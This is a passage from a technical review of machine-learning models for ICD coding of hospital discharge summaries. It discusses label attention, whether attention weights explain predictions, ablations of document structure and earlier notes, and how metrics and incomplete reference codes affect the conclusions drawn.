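| Average | 64.6 | 56.3 |

Averaging lowered micro F1 by 8.9 points, even though it combined only ten vectors. The attention weights within a chunk always add up to 1, so a chunk with no evidence for a code still produces a vector for it. If the evidence is in one chunk, averaging gives that chunk a tenth of the weight and the nine irrelevant ones the rest. In short summaries, some of those chunks contain only padding.

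Joining the vectors end to end lowered the score by 3.4 points. It discards nothing, so the loss must come from making the model harder to train. Each code's classifier now has 7,680 inputs instead of 768, and it has to learn separately what heart failure looks like in the first chunk, the second chunk and so on. Giving each chunk its own label attention over words, instead of sharing one set of attention weights across all chunks, also lowered the score by 2.2 points. Both results make sense if a phrase supports the same code wherever it occurs.

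Taking the maximum instead of using label attention lowered the score by only 0.7 points. For these 50 codes, keeping the strongest signal from any chunk works nearly as well as learning how much each chunk should count. This method differs slightly from the rule Gomes and colleagues used, because different entries can take their maxima from different chunks, so the result can still combine evidence from several places.

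Feucht and colleagues tried a harsher form of averaging. They encoded chunks with BERT and averaged them position by position, so one vector combined the first word piece of every chunk, the next combined the second, and so on. With a simple classifier, this model had a micro F1 of 41, compared with 45 for BERT on the first 512 word pieces alone. The scores varied by about three points between training runs, and the averaged model had a slightly better AUC, so the extra text had some value. But adding label attention after the averaging raised the model's micro F1 only to 43. By then each vector already mixed unrelated words, so label attention could not select individual phrases.

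### Finding words or relating them

In these results, label attention behaves like a phrase finder. It helps most when many codes would otherwise have to share one vector, and taking the maximum can replace much of it. Neither finding suggests that label attention relates one passage to another.

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, tested this more directly. They trained recurrent networks (LSTMs) on hospital notes, with and without attention. They also built a fixed substitute for attention from a bag-of-words logistic regression. Each word's relevance score was the absolute value of its regression weight, so "embolism" would score the same after "acute" as after "no". The table gives AUC out of 100.

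| Task | Bag of words | LSTM | LSTM with learned attention | LSTM with fixed word scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 70 | 63 | 71 | 71 |
| Death within a year | 82 | 74 | 83 | 82 |
| Complications of knee surgery | 80 | 66 | 79 | 81 |
| Complications of hip surgery | 76 | 63 | 75 | 78 |
| 25 common conditions | 86 | 78 | 86 | 85 |

Attention raised the LSTM's AUC by 8 to 13 points, but only to the level of the bag of words. Fixed scores did about as well, so most of the benefit came from picking out informative words, which the model could do without considering their context. On a measure that gives more weight to the rarer outcome, replacing learned attention with fixed scores lowered performance on three tasks and raised it on the two surgical ones. The largest changes were for death within a year (from 47 to 42) and complications of hip surgery (from 24 to 29).

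This isn't quite a test of ICD coding, because most of the tasks predict what will happen to the patient, and even the 25 conditions come from notes written before the intensive care stay ended, not from discharge summaries. The LSTM also still mixed context into the vectors that the fixed scores weighted.

Vu and colleagues argue the opposite, using the code for a personal history of prostate cancer, V10.46. In their example, several other conditions appear between the words "past medical history" and "prostate cancer". They argue that a model must highlight both fragments, which a convolution with a fixed window may not connect. Label attention can give weight to both, but summing their representations doesn't establish that the cancer belongs under that heading. In LAAT, the recurrent encoder would have to carry information from the heading forward to "prostate cancer". A good prediction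 for V10.46 might therefore be evidence that the encoder uses longer context, but it wouldn't show that label attention provided that context.

HiLAT incorrectly assigned the code for mechanical ventilation lasting less than 96 hours to a patient who came off the ventilator after seven days. The human coder had assigned the code for ventilation lasting 96 hours or more. Finding phrases about intubation is enough to tell that the patient was on a ventilator, but choosing between the two codes requires working out the time between two events.

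### Are attention weights an explanation?

Label attention gives every word a weight, and researchers often highlight the words with the largest weights to explain why a model assigned a code. Mullenbach and colleagues did this with CAML, and a physician found many of the highlighted snippets informative. But an explanation that a physician finds plausible may not be faithful, because the prediction may not have depended on the highlighted words.

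Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights are generally not faithful explanations of a model's predictions. Two of their tests used MIMIC-III discharge summaries. In one, the model predicted whether a summary carried the code for diabetes, and in the other, whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic. Each task required only one decision, so the model, an LSTM with attention, needed only one set of attention weights.

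They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word, and how sensitive it was to small changes in the word's input. The rankings agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.47 on the two medical tasks. A correlation of 0.4 on their scale means that two measures put about 70% of word pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. The two other measures agreed with each other considerably better on most tasks. This suggests that the low correlations weren't just due to hundreds of irrelevant words being ranked in arbitrary order, which should have lowered the agreement between those two measures as well.

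Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights in the trained model. Across their datasets, they could often shuffle the weights, or find a very different set, and get almost the same prediction. One reason is that an LSTM's vector for a word also contains information from neighbouring words. If the vector for "with" in "patient with diabetes" already represents the diabetes, moving weight between the two words has little effect on the prediction.

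Summaries that the model classified as diabetic were an exception. Shuffling their attention weights changed the prediction a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes, and that the prediction drops when the model gives them too little weight. Summaries without diabetes lack such words, and almost any weights gave a similar prediction.

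In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the attention weights from the model that produced them. Finding different weights for one document at a time doesn't show that a trained model would use them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding an alternative doesn't make the original wrong.

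They first tested whether the models needed attention by training the same LSTM with equal weights on every word. F1 fell by less than a point on two news datasets, which they dropped because attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it. On the medical tasks, F1 fell by 6.9 points for diabetes and 3.9 for anaemia.

They then replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word in isolation, and gave it various sets of attention weights. One set came from an adversarial LSTM, which they had trained to match the original's predictions but with attention weights as different as possible. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

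| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 77.5 | 93.8 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 70.6 | 89.9 |
| Isolated words, equal weights | 40.4 | 87.3 |
| Isolated words, their own learned weights | 69.9 | 92.0 |
| Isolated words, weights from the original LSTM | 75.3 | 93.1 |
| Isolated words, weights from the adversarial LSTM | 50.3 | 93.2 |

The diabetes column shows real dilution. With equal weights, the isolated-word network scored 40.4, not far above the 33 from calling every patient diabetic. The LSTM did much better with equal weights, probably because it spreads a cue over the neighbouring vectors. With the original LSTM's weights, the isolated-word network came within 2.2 points of the full model. So given suitable word weights, a model can make this decision almost without context. The LSTM did use context to compute those weights, but the isolated-word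 network still scored 69.9 with weights it learned itself.

Wiegreffe and Pinter take the usefulness of the original weights as evidence that those weights carry real information about which words matter. The adversarial weights were much less useful for diabetes, but that comparison is not entirely fair because the adversarial LSTM itself had an F1 of only 69.0. For anaemia, the adversarial weights worked as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few telling words made the original weights hard to replace, so the adversarial weights stayed closer to them.

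Wiegreffe and Pinter's results partly support Jain and Wallace's central point. Less extreme adversarial models matched the original F1 on both medical tasks while using substantially different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants the one faithful explanation of a prediction, but they maintain that attention can still provide a plausible explanation.

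Later work has provided evidence for both sides. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) repeated the adversarial training on the diabetes and anaemia tasks. It found that the weights still tracked how much information each position's vector carried about the output, almost as closely as in a normally trained model. In contrast, *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes models trained to give very little attention to certain words while still relying on them.

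## Removing document structure and earlier notes

Label attention can pick out a phrase anywhere in a summary, but the right code may also depend on which part the phrase comes from. For example, a past heart attack is coded differently from a current one. To find out how much models use this structure, researchers have cut summaries in different places and labelled, shuffled or dropped their sections. Others have added notes that staff wrote earlier in the stay.

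### What the headings tell a coder

Most MIMIC-III summaries have similar sections. Lu, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Semi-Structured Automatic ICD Coding via Tree-based Contrastive Learning*, found a "history of present illness" in 95% of them, a "past medical history" in 90%, a "brief hospital course" (the account of the stay) in 98% and a "discharge diagnosis" in 94%. But the wording and order vary, and the simpler text search in *Improving ICD coding using Chapter based Named Entities and Attentional Models* (2024) found a discharge diagnosis in only 76% of summaries.

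*Automatic ICD coding exploiting discourse structure and reconciled code embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient with heart failure whose past history includes a neck operation. The operation is unrelated to the current stay, so it gets no code. Headings also help clarify abbreviations, since "BS" probably means blood sugar under laboratory results and breath sounds under physical examination.

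In *Model selection meets clinical semantics*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) report that the coders they consulted at a Taiwanese hospital work mainly from the discharge diagnosis. But Lu and colleagues point out that this section typically gives only the primary diagnoses, while the hospital's codes include the secondary ones. In a sample summary from the Taiwanese study, the diagnosis section lists a broken wrist, a kidney problem and cancer, and the patient's hypertension appears only as a plus sign under past history. The study also found that giving a fine-tuned language model more sections consistently improved its predictions. As with the Dutch cardiology letters, a model can gain from those extra sections without relating them to one another.

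### Splitting at paragraph breaks

If document structure helps, a model should do better when its chunks follow the paragraphs than when they are cut at arbitrary points. Dai and colleagues tested this with their chunk model on the top-50 task and the European human rights cases.

| Chunks | Maximum input (word pieces) | Summaries, micro F1 | Summaries, macro F1 | Legal cases, micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
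| Equal pieces | 4,096 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 81.2 |
| Paragraphs | 4,096 | 62.9 | 55.2 | 80.1 |
| Paragraphs | 6,144 | 65.4 | 57.8 | 80.5 |
| Paragraphs | 8,192 | 66.0 | 58.8 | 81.3 |

The fixed chunk length can explain why paragraph chunks did much worse on discharge summaries. To make all chunks the same length, the software fills short paragraphs with blanks and cuts the ends off long ones. With chunks of 128 word pieces, an input of 4,096 has room for 32 paragraphs. A line about allergies with only 10 word pieces takes up a whole chunk, leaving 118 positions blank. In a summary with 60 short paragraphs, the last 28 would be left out of the input.

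Dai and colleagues note that paragraph splitting needs a longer input to hold the same information. Doubling the input limit recovered 3.1 of the 5.6 points lost on summaries and all of the loss on legal cases. Some of the remaining gap may come from the cut-off ends of long paragraphs, which a higher limit doesn't restore. The equal pieces also overlapped, which added about half a point. The experiment therefore mostly measures how much of the text the model receives, and gives little evidence about whether models benefit from document structure.

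### Labelling the sections

Zhang and colleagues gave the model the document's section structure directly. They found over 10,000 different headings in MIMIC-III and kept the 100 most common, which made up 93% of heading occurrences. A simple classifier assigned each section to one of these 100 types from its words. The coding model learned a vector for each type and added it to the vector of every word in the section, so "anaemia" had a different starting vector under past history than under discharge diagnosis.

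In a recurrent network with label attention, this raised full-code micro F1 from 56.2 to 58.3 and macro F1 from 9.7 to 11.5, averaged over five training runs. Macro F1 rose by 3.9 points for codes with at least 50 examples but by only 1.1 points for codes with five or fewer.

These gains are good evidence that coding depends on the section. A heading can be hundreds of words away from the phrase it governs. The recurrent network could in principle have carried the heading's information that far, as Vu and colleagues hoped for the history of prostate cancer, but it apparently didn't do so reliably. Attaching the section type to every word makes this unnecessary, because "anaemia, in past history" is then a local cue. One of 100 section labels seems to be enough to supply this kind of distant context.

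One of the paper's examples is a patient who became anaemic after bleeding. The network without section types predicted unspecified anaemia, with some of its attention on the old anaemia in the past history. The network with section types focused on the bleeding in the hospital course and correctly predicted anaemia due to blood loss. This is a single chosen case, and attention weights are an uncertain guide to what a prediction depended on.

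### Shuffling and dropping sections

Lu and colleagues instead made the structure less reliable during training. They shuffled each summary's sections and removed each section with a probability of 0.3 on the top-50 task and 0.2 on the full-code task. They tested the models on complete summaries in the original order.

They combined this with a pretraining step that taught the encoder to give similar vectors to two sections of the same summary. For sections from different summaries, the target similarity depended on how close the patients' codes were in the ICD hierarchy. To calculate it, they drew each patient's codes as a tree that included all the broader categories above them, and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into the other:

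similarity = 1 − 2 × edits / (n − 1),

where n is the number of different nodes in the two trees together. Two edits and six nodes give 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Two patients can therefore count as slightly similar even if they have no code in common.

Together, the two steps raised top-50 micro F1 by 0.3 to 1.2 points in all seven models tested. In a separate test on three of these models, each step helped on its own, and shuffling and dropping sections helped slightly more than the pretraining.

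Models that depended heavily on the order of sections should have done worse after this training. Douglas and colleagues' model lost 1.5 points when they shuffled its input, but they moved individual phrases and headings, whereas this training kept the text within each section together. Lu and colleagues didn't shuffle the test summaries, so this isn't a clean test of order. Random changes also give the model many versions of each training summary, which helps when data are scarce. On a test of 50 rare codes with only 249 training summaries, the two steps raised PLM-ICD's macro F1 from 22.6 to 30.3.

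Dropping sections during training probably also stops a model from relying too much on the diagnosis list. In the paper's example, a patient with cancer of the oesophagus had four codes, and the original model missed two, for a breathing tube and a history of smoking. The retrained model found both. The evidence for them was a line about the tube in a chest X-ray result and the words "former smoker" under social history. Both are local cues outside the diagnosis and procedure lists, so here the training made the model better at searching the summary, but there is no sign that the model related the sections to one another.

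### Partitions that ignore the headings

Kim, Yoo and Kim (2022), in *An Automatic ICD Coding Network Using Partition-Based Label Attention*, also tried to use the separate topics in summaries, but they cut each summary into a fixed number of partitions instead of following its headings. A Longformer pretrained on clinical text encodes each partition separately, and an LSTM then runs over the combined result. The model applies label attention twice, once to the whole text and once within each partition.

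The second round is meant to catch evidence that the first one misses. Suppose a summary mentions a condition twice, with relevance scores of 8 and 5. In a single softmax, the weaker mention gets at most e⁵ / (e⁸ + e⁵), or about 5% of the weight. If it is in a separate partition, it is weighted only against the words around it.

Six partitions gave a top-50 micro F1 of 73.0, compared with 72.2 for the model without partitions. Scores stayed between 72.6 and 73.0 for any number of partitions from two to ten, so the position of the cuts seems to matter little. The comparison is flawed because the partitioned model accepted up to 8,192 word pieces and the other only 4,096. On summaries longer than 4,096 word pieces, the partitioned model's lead grew to 1.8 points. Coverage may not be the whole explanation, because removing only the partition-level attention while keeping the partitioned encoding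 still lowered the score by 0.6 points.

Kim and colleagues show a summary that mentions a transfusion twice, once as "PRBCs" (packed red blood cells) and once as "blood transfusions". The model without partitions didn't detect "PRBCs" or assign the transfusion code, while the partitioned model did both. It did so by detecting another mention, which doesn't require connecting the two mentions.

Removing the LSTM, which can carry information from one partition to the next, lowered micro F1 by 1.2 points. Kim and colleagues kept the Longformer's weights fixed during training, so the LSTM was the only part of the encoder that could adapt to coding. The drop could therefore come from losing that adaptation or from no longer combining information across partitions.

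### Adding earlier notes

A discharge summary is only part of the record. *Modelling Temporal Document Sequences for Clinical ICD Coding* (Ng, Santos and Rei, 2023) reports an average of 33 documents and 10,442 words per stay in the top-50 data. Discharge summaries make up less than a fifth of those words.

Their model encodes up to 32 chunks of 512 word pieces each. It adds information about each chunk's position and note type, then applies a further transformer layer in which every word piece can attend to every other across all the notes, and finally applies label attention. About 45% of stays had more text than the model could take, so for these they took the latest note of each type, then the second latest of each, and so on until the input was full.

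Test micro F1 rose from 72.6 to 73.3 and macro F1 from 66.6 to 67.9 when the model used all notes instead of discharge summaries alone. This gain might come from the extra notes containing more mentions for the model to find. Ng and colleagues removed the layer that connects the chunks and retrained the model to test whether relating them to one another mattered. The table gives micro F1 on the development set, averaged over five runs.

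| Input | With the connecting layer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 73.2 | 73.3 |
| All notes | 74.0 | 73.6 |

The layer made no real difference on discharge summaries alone, which supports omitting it, as PLM-ICD does. It helped with all notes. Earlier notes added 0.8 points when the chunks could influence each other and only 0.3 when they couldn't, so more than half of the gain seems to depend on this interaction. This is some of the better evidence for long-range integration in ICD coding, and it makes sense clinically, because a later note may confirm or rule out a condition suspected in an earlier one.

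The difference is only 0.4 points, though, and test scores varied by about 0.3 between runs. The layer might also be doing something simpler than linking facts, such as learning how much weight to give each type of note. The order of the notes hardly seemed to matter. Removing the information about their sequence lowered the score by 0.2 points, although the model may have picked up some of the order from the text.

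The amount of text mattered more. With 16 chunks instead of 32, the score fell to 73.0, slightly below the score for discharge summaries alone. Using the first 32 chunks of the stay instead of the last 32 lowered the score from 73.8 to 68.4, presumably because the discharge summary comes at the end and is cut off in long stays.

### Predicting codes before discharge

In *Continuous Predictive Modeling of Clinical Notes and ICD Codes*, Hernandez Caralt, Ng and Rei (2024) trained a model to predict the final codes at every point in a patient's hospital stay, using only the notes written by then. The table gives its results for the top 50 codes.

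| Notes available | Micro F1 | Micro AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 days | 46.0 | 82.9 |
| First 5 days | 50.3 | 85.4 |
| First 13 days | 52.9 | 87.0 |
| Everything before the discharge summary | 53.5 | 87.3 |
| Everything, including the discharge summary | 70.3 | 94.6 |

Two days of notes are already quite informative. Assigning all 50 codes to every patient would give a micro F1 of only about 21, since the average stay in the test set has six of these codes. Some of the codes are for long-standing conditions that an early note may name directly, so a model could score well at this stage without clinical inference.

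Adding the discharge summary raises the score by 16.8 points, although most of what it describes happened earlier and should have left some trace in the notes. Once the summary is included, the earlier notes add almost nothing. The model scored 71.0 on the development set with only the last 16 chunks and 71.1 with all of them, an average of 48 per patient. Without the summary, keeping only the last 16 chunks lowered the score from 54.3 to 37.9.

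Part of the jump must come from how hospitals code, since coders rely heavily on the discharge summary, and it may contain diagnoses that no earlier note states. The model also compresses each chunk into a single vector, which lowered the score of Ng and colleagues' model by 2.3 points. But a model good at combining scattered findings should depend on the summary less than this one does. The doctor who writes the summary has already worked through the test results, suspicions and treatments of the whole stay and stated the conclusions, which are much easier for a model to find.

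## What a small drop in score can and cannot prove

Several of the ablations described so far barely changed the score. When Dai and colleagues cut Longformer's window to a sixteenth of its size, micro F1 fell by 0.6 points. When Ng and colleagues removed the layer that connects chunks, the score on discharge summaries didn't fall at all. When Douglas and colleagues replaced whole summaries with lists of phrases, the score fell by 0.8 points. A small drop is weaker evidence than it seems that coding models don't use the wider context.

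### Losing every hard code

Suppose the summaries in a test set have 1,000 correct codes between them. A model finds 600, misses 400 and adds 400 wrong ones, so its micro F1 is

2·600 / (2·600 + 400 + 400) = 0.600.

Suppose also that 50 of the 1,000 codes require long-range integration, and that the model finds 30 of these. An experimenter then removes whatever lets the model connect distant passages, and it loses all 30. Micro F1 becomes

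2·570 / (2·570 + 400 + 430) = 0.579.

The score drops from 60.0 to 57.9, although the model now misses every code that tests whether it can relate parts of a document. If it also assigns a wrong code in place of each one it misses, such as an adverse effect of the wrong drug, the score drops to 57.0.

By the same formula, a drop of 0.8 points from 60.0 is a net loss of about 11 correct codes per 1,000. A small drop therefore shows that, on this benchmark, few correct predictions depended on the removed part in a way that the model couldn't make up for.

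But this is a net figure. Douglas and colleagues found that their full-text and filtered models each did better on some codes. If a model loses 30 hard codes but gains 20 easy ones because its input has fewer distractions, its micro F1 is still 59.3.

The complete model may also have been failing on the hard codes before the ablation. If it found only 5 of the 50, losing all 5 would lower the score by about a third of a point. An ablation measures only what a model loses, so a small drop can't show whether the task needs no long-range integration or the model was never good at it.

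### Rare codes have little left to lose

This matters most for rare codes. *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* found that all its models struggled with them. Liu and Nguyen later tested a convolutional model on the roughly 18,000 ICD-10 codes that occur fewer than ten times in MIMIC-IV. Its micro F1 was 8.4, rising to 10.7 when they added records coded in ICD-9 to the training data. If a model can only code some of these diseases by connecting distant passages, removing that ability will barely lower its score, because it was already missing nearly all of them.

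Macro F1 gives rare codes more weight, but failing on a few codes still barely changes the average. In the cleaned version of MIMIC-III that Gomes and colleagues used, the rarest tenth of the 3,681 codes have only one to four test examples each. A model would have to go from perfect to zero on 37 codes to lower macro F1 by one point. Macro F1 also can't show whether a code is hard because it is rare or because it needs context.

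How researchers calculate macro F1 also matters, since the correction in *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* doubled the score. One pitfall is that a code's F1 is 0/0 if the code never occurs in the test set and the model never predicts it. Counting this as 0 lowers the average. If half the codes are like this, the macro score is half what it would be without them.

The original PLM-ICD paper reports a macro F1 of 10.4 on MIMIC-III, while the retest reports 26.6, even though their micro F1 scores are nearly the same (59.8 and 59.6). The retest calculated macro F1 differently and also dropped codes with fewer than ten occurrences, so the new calculation explains only part of the difference. A one-point drop in macro F1 in an older paper may therefore correspond to a drop of two points or more in a newer one.

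### What common codes and AUC leave out

Much of the evidence about windows, chunks and label attention comes from the top-50 task. Gan and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't validate a method on this task alone. Of the 25 coding studies they list, eight reported only top-50 results, and four more reported both tasks but used the top-50 results to emphasise their contribution. Extending the list of codes helps less than one might expect, because even the 800 most common codes in MIMIC-III include all the codes assigned in only about 20% of hospital stays.

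They also show that conclusions from one task don't reliably hold for the other. When they ranked six retrained models by macro AUC, the plain convolutional network beat two of the others on the top 50 codes but came last on the full set. If the ranking of whole models can change between tasks, so can the effect of a single component, as seemed to happen when Mullenbach and colleagues added label attention.

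Gan and colleagues are also wary of AUC, which some ablations report instead of F1. In the retest, PLM-ICD has a macro AUC above 95 on all three datasets, but its mean average precision, which depends on how many of the highest-ranked codes are correct, is below 70. The two scores differ so much because almost every code is absent from almost every summary. Suppose a code applies to 10 of 10,000 summaries, and the model ranks 100 wrong summaries above all the right ones. Its AUC is 99.0, although only 10 of its top 110 summaries (9%) are correct. If an ablation doubles the number of wrong summaries ranked above the right ones to 200, the AUC falls only to 98.0, but the share of correct summaries in the top 210 is just 5%.

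A stricter measure is the share of stays for which a model gets every code right, since missing one hard code fails the stay. Gan and colleagues recommend it because hospitals use it to evaluate human coders. It doesn't help with ablations yet because the scores are too low to fall much. None of the six models exceeded 1.1%, and Douglas and colleagues measured 0.44% with full summaries and 0.45% with their phrase lists.

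### Retrained models find substitutes

Most of these experiments retrained the model after removing something, which lets it learn other ways to reach the same codes.

It can use another mention of the same fact. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023), in *MDACE*, had professional coders mark the evidence for each code in MIMIC-III charts. In the 52 charts where the coders tried to mark all of it, they found an average of 107 passages for 31 codes, or more than three per code. If a code has three mentions and an ablation removes each with a probability of one half, at least one survives in

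1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

of cases. These charts contain several notes each, so a single discharge summary probably has fewer repeats.

Models such as PLM-ICD can also assign T46.1X5A just because a summary mentions both diltiazem and a drug reaction. Suppose 50 test summaries mention both, and diltiazem caused the reaction in 40 of them. A model that can link the reaction to the right drug could classify all 50 correctly, for an F1 of 1. A model retrained without that ability can learn to assign the code to all 50. It then finds all 40 correct codes and adds 10 wrong ones, for an F1 of 80 / (80 + 10) = 0.89. Completely losing the ability to link the reaction to the right drug therefore lowers the score for this code by only 11 points, because diltiazem caused most of the reactions.

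A model may be able to use context even when a particular dataset doesn't require it. Researchers ran into this problem in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Classifiers trained on the second sentence alone do better than chance, even though the question makes no sense without the first. This doesn't prove that models trained on both sentences ignore the first one.

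Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a model with partial input had labelled correctly and edited the missing context so that the right answer changed. Models trained on the full input could use the new context, even when it conflicted with strong cues in the rest of the example. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models trained on full inputs do rely on such cues as shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

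Douglas and colleagues' phrase lists are also a partial input. The score of 58.8 shows that the lists contain nearly enough information for this benchmark. It doesn't show whether a model trained on whole summaries ignores the rest of the text. Testing that would require edited summaries, such as one in which the rash is a reaction to a different drug.

### Training runs and settings

Some of the small drops may be due to chance. PLM-ICD's scores varied by about 0.3 points between training runs. If that is the standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.3, or 0.42 points, and about one pair of identical models in twenty would differ by more than 0.8 points. Douglas and colleagues found a difference of 0.8 points with one run of each model. Their training set was larger, so their scores may vary less, but one run of each model isn't enough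 to tell. With five runs of each, the one-in-twenty margin for the difference between average scores would be under 0.4 points.

Removing a component also changes how many parameters a model has and how easily it trains. When Liu, Perez-Concha and colleagues joined HiLAT's chunk vectors end to end, the model scored 3.4 points lower, although it still had all the information. Conversely, a simpler model may be easier to train, which would hide some of the harm from losing a useful component.

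Researchers often choose settings for the complete model and reuse them for the reduced one. *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* found that several published models had underperformed because they were poorly configured. According to Gan and colleagues, it also found that most models did significantly worse without a tuned decision threshold. A reduced model that keeps the old threshold may therefore lose points for reasons unrelated to context. A fair comparison would tune both models with equal effort and give each its own threshold.

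### Errors in the reference codes

All these scores measure agreement with the codes the hospital assigned, which are often incomplete. Searle and colleagues looked for omissions by running MedCAT, a program that recognises medical terms and links them to codes, on the discharge diagnosis sections of MIMIC-III. They restricted it to the 400 most frequent codes and improved it with manual annotations. Two reviewers, one a qualified coder, checked a sample of 1,580 codes that the program had found but the hospital had not assigned, and judged 88% of them correct.

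For the ten most frequent codes, Searle and colleagues estimated that between 0% and 35% of occurrences were missing. Hypertension, the most frequent, was missing about 3,300 times, or 16%. These are possible omissions, since a listed diagnosis doesn't always justify a separate code. In some cases of sepsis, for example, the hospital had probably used a more specific code based on details elsewhere in the summary. But the program searched only one section of each summary, so it would also have failed to find omissions whose evidence was elsewhere.

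Longer diagnosis lists tended to have more possible omissions (correlation 0.50). The reference codes may therefore be least complete for patients with many interacting conditions, whose records are most likely to require connecting separate facts.

Cheng and colleagues found even less agreement when their coders recoded 302 inpatient charts from scratch. Only 2,370 of the hospital's 5,250 codes (45.1%) reappeared. The coders could see the hospital's codes and go back to look for evidence of any they had missed, so simple oversight is unlikely to explain most of the gap. More than 37% of the stays had no surgical notes, which the coders needed for procedure codes, and Cheng and colleagues attribute 33% of the missing codes to this. Leaving those codes out raises the agreement to only about 55%. Coding rules had also changed since the original coding, but Cheng and colleagues couldn't check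 how much that mattered.

The new coders also added 1,044 codes that the hospital had not assigned. If they were a model and the hospital's codes were the answer key, their micro F1 would be

2·2,370 / (5,250 + 3,414) = 0.547.

PLM-ICD scores 59.8 on MIMIC-III. Comparing this score with the coders' is unfair to the coders, who followed newer rules and weren't trying to reproduce the old codes. But the comparison suggests that some of a model's score comes from learning one hospital's habits, which may not require much understanding of the patient.

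Missing reference codes can also make an ablation look less harmful. In the worked example, suppose that the hospital had overlooked 10 of the 30 hard codes that the model found. Those 10 correct predictions would then count as errors, so losing them would improve the score. Losing all 30 would give

2·580 / (2·580 + 390 + 420) = 0.589,

a drop of 1.1 points instead of 2.1. This may not be far-fetched. When Douglas and colleagues examined 200 predictions that counted as false positives, they found that in 45% of cases the text behind the prediction fully covered the code's description.

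### Scoring the hard codes separately

In a better test, the experimenter would sort the cases by type of evidence before training a model, then score each group separately. One group would have codes with dispersed evidence, such as a reaction on one page and the drug that caused it on another. Another would have conditional codes, where the right code for one statement depends on a second; for example, the code for hypertension changes if the patient also has heart failure. For both groups, the experimenter would measure the share of codes the model finds. In the worked example, that share falls from 60% to 0%.

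Negated conditions need a different measure, because a ruled-out embolism should not be coded. The experimenter would count how often the model wrongly assigns a code for it.

Yock, Cao and colleagues come closest to this in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026). They selected 153 MIMIC-IV summaries with a total of 480 codes for injuries, poisoning or their external causes. The official guidelines require several matching codes for these cases. A broken hip may need one code for the fracture, another for the fall and a third for the place where it happened. T46.1X5A from the invented summary also belongs to this part of the ICD. The table gives PLM-ICD's micro F1, with 95% confidence intervals, on these codes and on a separate sample of 150 summaries with all kinds of codes.

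| Occurrences of the code in training | All codes | Injury and external-cause codes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 22.7 (17–28) | 25.6 (20–31) |
| 101 to 1,000 | 47.1 (44–51) | 37.5 (30–45) |
| Over 1,000 | 65.6 (63–68) | 43.5 (36–51) |

Among common codes (those that occur more than 1,000 times in training), PLM-ICD scores 22 points lower on injuries and external causes than on codes in general. Rarity alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, although these codes may still differ a lot in frequency. This weakness would not be visible in an overall score. The contrast is even greater for a version of Motzfeldt and colleagues' language-model system, which had the best score of any system on rare codes in general (56.0) but scored below 3 on injury and external-cause codes at every frequency.

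However, Yock and colleagues grouped the codes by ICD chapter, not by where the evidence is. A fracture and the fall that caused it may be in the same sentence. The guidelines require a code for the place even when the summary doesn't mention a place, so a model can get that code right by learning that it usually accompanies an injury. The low scores may therefore reflect coding rules more than difficulty connecting distant passages. The reference codes for external causes are also doubtful, since they were one of the main things the MDACE coders initially disagreed about. Some coders left them out because they are not essential for billing.

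No published dataset seems to permit the full test. MDACE records the position of the evidence for each code, which is most of what the test needs. But the annotation tool couldn't link separate passages as joint evidence, and Cheng and colleagues warn that some evidence may be missing when the passages are far apart. The inpatient coders also marked only enough text to justify each code. Conditions the patient didn't have were not annotated, because they received no code.

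The summaries that Douglas and colleagues annotated could fill part of this gap. The annotations mark 2,187 phrases as absent and 1,796 as hypothetical but don't link them to codes, so someone would have to match each phrase to the code it might wrongly trigger.

The test wouldn't need a huge dataset. If one code in twenty depends on dispersed evidence, the 3,414 codes in the MDACE inpatient charts include about 170 of them. If a model found 60% of these, the margin of error would be about seven points either way, which is small enough to detect a serious failure. The coders would mainly have to go back through the charts and link the passages that belong together.

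## Which words the predictions depend on

Researchers have compared the passages that human coders marked in MDACE with the words that coding models rely on. To find these words, they delete parts of a model's input and measure how its predictions change. They don't retrain the model, so it can replace the deleted words only with other cues in the text that it learned to use during its original training.

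### Two deletion tests

The tests start with a ranking of the words in a summary by how much each seems to matter for a given code. One test deletes the top-ranked words, and the other deletes everything else. If the ranking is right, the model should no longer predict the code without the top-ranked words but should still predict it from those words alone.

Researchers call the two results comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Both measure the share of the code's probability that the model loses:

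loss = (probability with full text − probability with altered text) / probability with full text.

Suppose a model gives atrial fibrillation a probability of 0.90 for the invented summary. Removing the words "atrial fibrillation" lowers the probability to 0.09, and keeping only those two words gives 0.81. Comprehensiveness is (0.90 − 0.09) / 0.90 = 0.90, and sufficiency is (0.90 − 0.81) / 0.90 = 0.10. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

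The two tests can disagree. If a summary names a disease three times and the ranking puts only one mention at the top, deleting that mention barely changes the prediction, although the mention alone would be enough to produce it. Conversely, deleting "heart failure" would remove a correct prediction of I11.0, but those two words alone shouldn't produce it, because the code also requires hypertension.

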